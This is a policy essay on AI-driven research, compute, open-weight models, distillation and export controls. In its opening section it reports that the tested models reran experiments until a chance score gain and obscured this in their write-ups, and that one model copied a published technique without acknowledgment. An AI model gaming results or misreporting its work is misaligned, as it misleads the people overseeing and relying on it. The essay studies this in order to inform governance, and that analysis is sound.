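Epoch AI tested whether a model can do AI research without human help (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It chose a training technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had seen the paper on it. Each model got 3,000 hours of chip time, or about sixteen days on eight chips, and had to invent its own technique that beat a strong baseline, without internet access.

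Neither model came close to matching the human technique. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, apparently by reusing older methods. But its version made training much slower, and adjusting for time reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's technique produced essentially no gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and their write-ups obscured this. Fable 5's notes describe the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A laboratory using such a model would need a skilled person to check everything the model reported.

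Newer models probably had the paper in their training data, but even they could not match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly copying the published technique without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the technique and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text. So these models have trouble both coming up with an idea and carrying it out. Human newcomers have roughly the same trouble reproducing a result from a paper alone.

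The study covers only one technique, which is a small sample, and does not cover the stronger models that companies keep to themselves. Part of its apparent conflict with METR's assessment arises because METR looked at experienced researchers using AI, while Epoch AI looked at AI without them. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a similar result from Epoch AI's test on ordinary office and research tasks, in which the best models scored 65% on average.

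For now, AI probably makes good researchers more valuable, since each can direct far more work. A laboratory therefore loses more when one leaves than it did two years ago. Laboratories may also need fewer researchers, and beginners are presumably the first they can do without.

### From people to compute

If models do learn to work alone, chips will matter more and hiring less. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which progress in methods depends on research labour $L$ and experimental compute $E$:

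$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times E^{0.45}$$

Take two laboratories with equally many equally good researchers, one of which has ten times the compute. It improves its methods $10^{0.45}$, or 2.8, times as fast. The poorer laboratory can make up for this by hiring, although it would need 6.6 times as many researchers. Now let AI do all the research. The number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on its chips, so a tenfold advantage in compute becomes a tenfold advantage in labour too:

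$$10^{0.55} \times 10^{0.45} = 10$$

If both laboratories have equally capable models, the richer one now improves its methods ten times as fast, and no amount of recruiting will help the poorer one. The gap is wider if the richer laboratory does not share its best model.

The formula may exaggerate how useful extra labour is. Whitfill and Wu's second model treated labour and experimental compute as strong complements. If that is right, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips to test their ideas, and compute would still be the constraint, but sooner. According to Cunningham and colleagues, people could also remain scarce, because if AI can do most parts of the research but lacks taste, progress will depend on the few people who have it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent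 further acceleration over the next year. METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks is also redacted.

Automation would make a laboratory's research effort harder to see from outside. Hiring thousands of engineers leaves traces in visas, job advertisements and office leases, but starting thousands of AI researchers in an existing data centre leaves almost none. A government would therefore have to ask how the company divides its compute, which compute thresholds would not reveal. Tadepalli thinks his result favours rules on research compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how compute is allocated, the share of AI research that AI performs, and how well people oversee that work. But Bot Mutiny reports that partway through METR's visit, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of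 how it splits compute between capabilities and safety.

Automation would also weaken controls on people. Travel bans, licences for foreign staff and the proposed restrictions on research all depend on expertise being held only by people. Barnett points out that a model able to do AI research could improve methods quickly without any large training run. Anyone who obtained a copy could use it in place of a research staff, and would need only enough chips to run it.

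## Trained models: open weights and distillation

The argument's fourth premise, that developers need only methods, compute, energy, data and talent, omits finished models. Anyone who downloads a finished model or trains on its answers can avoid much of what its developer spent on chips, electricity, text and engineering.

### What a downloaded model replaces

Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the leading open-weight models total about one terabyte. Downloading them at one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours.

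How many chips "a few" means depends mostly on memory, because the weights have to fit on the chips. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a terabyte needs at least 13 of them, plus some room for the work in progress. At the 1.65 kilowatts per chip used earlier, the contrast looks like this:

| | Training a frontier model | Running one copy of a leading open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 10,000–100,000 | 13 or more |
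| Power | 17–165 megawatts | About 21 kilowatts |
| Training text | Tens of trillions of tokens | None |
| People | Hundreds of researchers and engineers | A few engineers |

Open-weight models are getting larger, however. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At four bits per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes and would need at least 18 H100s, two more than the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. But the treaty's limit is based on computing power, not memory. The H200 is as fast as the H100 and holds 141 gigabytes, so 16 H200s could run Kimi K3 without exceeding the limit.

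A cap on memory would close that gap for a while. Barnett mentions one as a defence against training spread over many small clusters, and it would also restrict which models those clusters could run. The cap would become less effective as small models improve. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less.

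Chips still limit what people can do with a downloaded model. A dozen are enough for a research group or a criminal gang, but a company with millions of users needs thousands. Downloading the weights also gives someone only the capabilities that model already has. To go further, they have to train it themselves, usually without the original training data or the team that assembled it.

### How far behind the frontier they are

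Testers usually measure the lag by finding the first closed model that scored as well as a given open one, then counting the months between the two releases. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Those 8 points are equivalent to about 3.4 times the training compute, by the relationship Cunningham and colleagues found. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag at three months.

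Government testers have found similar or somewhat longer lags for open-weight models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, examined GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and about equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

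*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also concentrates on hacking. It puts GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on short tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks. Open models from January to September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's own index of hacking ability.

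These averages hide large differences between tests. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and two closed Anthropic models show how much the choice matters:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| Translating programs into another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
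| Building attacks on a browser component (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

All three models score near the top on the mathematics and science tests, so the scores don't distinguish them. PortBench is harder, and CAISI keeps it private so that no developer can train on it. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI measured it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, finds the same pattern, with open models lagging by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

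Developers' own estimates of how far their models trail the frontier deserve some suspicion, and so do headlines. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek considered V4-Pro three to six months behind, while CAISI estimated about eight. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) after Kimi K3 overtook Opus 4.8 in a ranking by the evaluator Arena. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model did much worse than its American rivals at exploiting software flaws.

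Open-weight models seem to lag released closed models by about four to eight months, and their lag behind unreleased models is longer. But a government that restricts only closed models cannot count on keeping a capability from small groups for much more than half a year.

In April 2026, Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. By September, an American developer had reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits at a comparable level, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026). The committees' chairmen conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. One developer's comparison is thin evidence that the lag has shrunk, and Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months suggests that it has not.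 Either way, defenders have little time. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

### American companies on Chinese models

The two committees spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Their case studies were Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One of its assistants handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day between guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one.

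An export office can license a shipment of chips because a seller has to deliver them, but Airbnb could obtain Qwen without a sale, a contract or a delivery. The committees had to learn from the companies themselves that they were using such models, and the committees acknowledge that much of the use elsewhere in the economy is hard to track. Their three cases, which they call illustrative, cannot show how common the practice is.

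The chairmen compare these models with Huawei's telecoms equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI models could be harder to remove, because a company can adapt and rename a model and pass it on inside another product. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer goes bankrupt or Beijing forbids further exports.

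Customers would depend on a supplier because they need the next version of its model. The committees note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A customer who disliked the new terms could stay with an ageing model or switch to another supplier, though the committees say switching can take months of work.

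### Training on another model's answers

A developer who cannot download a model can still learn from it through distillation, which means sending it many questions and training a weaker model to produce similar answers. The stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. In distillation, strictly defined, the student is trained on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next word. Outsiders rarely get these probabilities, so they usually train on the teacher's text alone.

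DeepSeek tested this in 2025 by training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the output of R1. Epoch AI compares the results on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on the science test GPQA:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
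| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to its teacher in mathematics. The smallest still did well on MATH but had learned very little on GPQA, where guessing would get 25%. Small models apparently pick up a method of working more easily than knowledge.

This kind of training is cheap. Epoch AI puts the amount of text needed to distill R1 at around 4 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb used earlier, training the 32-billion-parameter student on that much text takes

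$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (4 \times 10^{9}) \approx 7.7 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP}$$

Eight H100s could do this in less than four days. But Alibaba had already trained the student on about 18 trillion tokens, which by the same rule took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as R1 itself. The experiment therefore depended on two models that each took a large amount of compute to train, the teacher and the student.

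Epoch AI measures the saving by estimating how much more compute an ordinary model would have needed in its initial training to reach the same score. The estimate is several times more for GPQA and at least a hundred times more for MATH. Such a large difference suggests that neither test is a good guide to general ability.

The broader evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Its developers used distillation along with other techniques, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can yield several-fold savings,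 but probably not tenfold, if the student model has to be good at many things.

There are several reasons to expect distillation to fall short. Student models lose abilities as they get smaller, and developers may tune them to do well on familiar tests, so their scores may overstate their abilities. The leading laboratories can also keep their best models to themselves or sell access only to selected customers. Most importantly, a model needs practice tasks to become good at reasoning in many settings, so its developer needs those tasks and the compute to run them, in addition to the teacher model's answers.

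Suppose distillation cuts the compute a developer needs by a factor of four. A developer with 10% of the leader's compute would then perform like one with 40%, and its gap with the leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index would shrink from about 15 points to 6. The measured gap of 8 points is close to this estimate, although better data and efficient engineering could produce the same result. Like copying methods, distillation gives a follower no obvious way to overtake the leader.

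### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It said the three had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The three companies' alleged gains differed widely. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks is enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. Those tokens would have cost about $1.5 million at $15 per million, the price Anthropic charged for output from its mid-sized model. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, they would have yielded about 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of the amount needed to distill R1. The alleged distillation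 could therefore explain a good deal of MiniMax's progress but probably little of DeepSeek's.

DeepSeek had already answered a similar charge about OpenAI's models. In a paper on R1 published in *Nature* in 2025, it denied deliberately training on OpenAI's answers, but said that the web pages it had used contained many of them. The House Select Committee on China had found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful distillation. Test results can't settle the matter. In Epoch AI's data, the May 2025 version of R1, released three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched it with about an eighth of the training compute. Either distillation from a stronger model or very efficient training could explain this.

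Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders cannot inspect most of its evidence. The House committees offer some support, saying federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest answers. The American laboratories are in an awkward legal position. Text written entirely by a machine generally has no copyright in the United States, so they have to rely on their terms of use and fraud laws, and they also defend their own right to train on other people's writing.

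Developers have responded by making distillation harder. They look for accounts with suspicious patterns of questions, check who their customers are, and often hide their models' full reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy. According to PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act to punish foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models. The House committees also want to penalize such companies and share more information about threats.

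These measures can hinder distillation but can hardly end it. A blocked laboratory can buy the model's answers from an intermediary or collect those that users post online. The House committees report that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. A laboratory can also distill an open-weight model on its own chips, where no provider can see it.

### Where control is still possible

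The best opportunity to govern open weights comes before release, when the developer still decides who gets them. Companies change their release policies for commercial reasons. Epoch AI notes that Meta championed open models in 2024 and later backed away, while the Chinese company Baidu began releasing weights after DeepSeek's success. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk reportedly does not cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

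If the United States required a licence to release weights, the rule would face the free speech objections that Bernstein and Junger raised over encryption code. The government would have a somewhat better case than it had then, because a machine can run the weights directly and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code. But it could not require a licence for a release in Beijing. If the Chinese government restricted its own laboratories for commercial or military reasons, it would probably do more to keep dangerous models out of circulation than any American rule could.

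A developer that keeps its weights private can choose its customers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American technology companies early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, so that they could find flaws in their own and open-source software. Anthropic had barred companies majority-owned by Chinese entities from all its models since September 2025.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used public records of software flaws to measure the benefit of this access. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese companies. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, and the share that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from a starting rate of 1.4%. Chinese companies are an imperfect comparison because they follow different disclosure rules, but Mosk found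 no sign that those rules had changed around the launch.

This is good evidence that a few months' head start can be useful even if it cannot last. The head start also has drawbacks. Independent researchers who had specialised in these companies' software but lacked access reported 57% fewer flaws in it and moved on to other products. A private company also decided which firms, and in effect which countries, got the better defence.

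Choosing customers carefully doesn't protect a model if somebody steals its weights. A thief could copy them in the two-hour download described above, but a developer can slow the theft by limiting how fast data may leave its servers. Compressing the stolen weights would weaken that defence, and Barnett cites research on how to do this. Ordinary training also produces many copies on different chips, and engineers save earlier versions along the way, so even a developer that honestly deleted a dangerous model could not currently prove to another government that no copy survived.

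The United States briefly had an export control on model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a classification for them, ECCN 4E091, in the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration chose not to enforce it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

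The control would have helped the government supervise American companies that wanted to put their best models in foreign data centres. It would not have affected the models Airbnb uses, and it could not have recalled weights already published. Since its removal, a company may need a licence to export the chips that run a frontier model, even though the model itself no longer has its own classification.

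Governments can also refuse to buy or use certain models. A bill introduced in June 2025, the No Adversarial AI Act, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to China and other adversaries without special approval, according to MeriTalk. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House committees would go further, with 12 recommendations that include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

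Such a list would help honest suppliers, who may not know what their own suppliers used. But someone who wanted to conceal a model's origin could rename it and train it further. A procurement ban can keep Chinese models out of a power company's control room, but it doesn't stop hackers from downloading and using them.

In AISI's simulated network attacks, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The House committees accept that American developers offer no competitive open-weight alternative at the price customers want, and recommend building one. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

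### The case for releasing weights, and the case against

The price difference is one of the main arguments for open release. If several companies can run the same model, none of them can charge much more than the cost of running it. Without open models, a few laboratories would set the price and the rules for everyone else.

Open weights also make customers less dependent on a supplier. AISI points out that users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a particular task, and rely on a version that the provider cannot alter or withdraw. This matters to a hospital with confidential records, or to a country that fears the US or China might cut off its access. Releasing open weights can also serve the supplier's strategy. *Two Loops*, from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that cheap open models help Chinese factories adopt AI and generate data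 that improves later models.

Another benefit of open weights is that outsiders can examine the model. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own cloud servers, so it did not have to rely on Z.ai's service. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Security teams can also use open models for defense. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes the same systems can stop millions of other attacks.

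But a release is permanent. A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this with copies that others have downloaded. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks. The House committees say that a few thousand dollars of compute can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model. They also point to South Korea, where several large banks and other financial institutions were breached in September and October 2026. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

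The disagreement is partly about whether attackers or defenders benefit first. Delangue's critics reply that attackers adapt faster than their victims, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Mosk's results suggest that defenders can stay ahead if they get a strong model some months before everyone else. The results do not show what would happen if both sides got the model on the same day, as happens when a developer releases its weights.

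The case for restricting an open model also depends on what people can already download. Another model at the level of GLM-5.3 would give an attacker very little he lacks now, so forbidding it would sacrifice most of the benefits of openness for almost no safety. The first open model with a seriously dangerous new ability calls for more caution, because a developer who wrongly holds it back can still release it a few months later, but a wrong release can't be undone. This justifies testing models that go beyond what is already available and delaying their release, using the delay to repair software and strengthen other defences.

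Even if a dozen laboratories agreed to delay releasing their model weights, a thirteenth could end the delay for all of them by publishing its own weights as a one-terabyte file.
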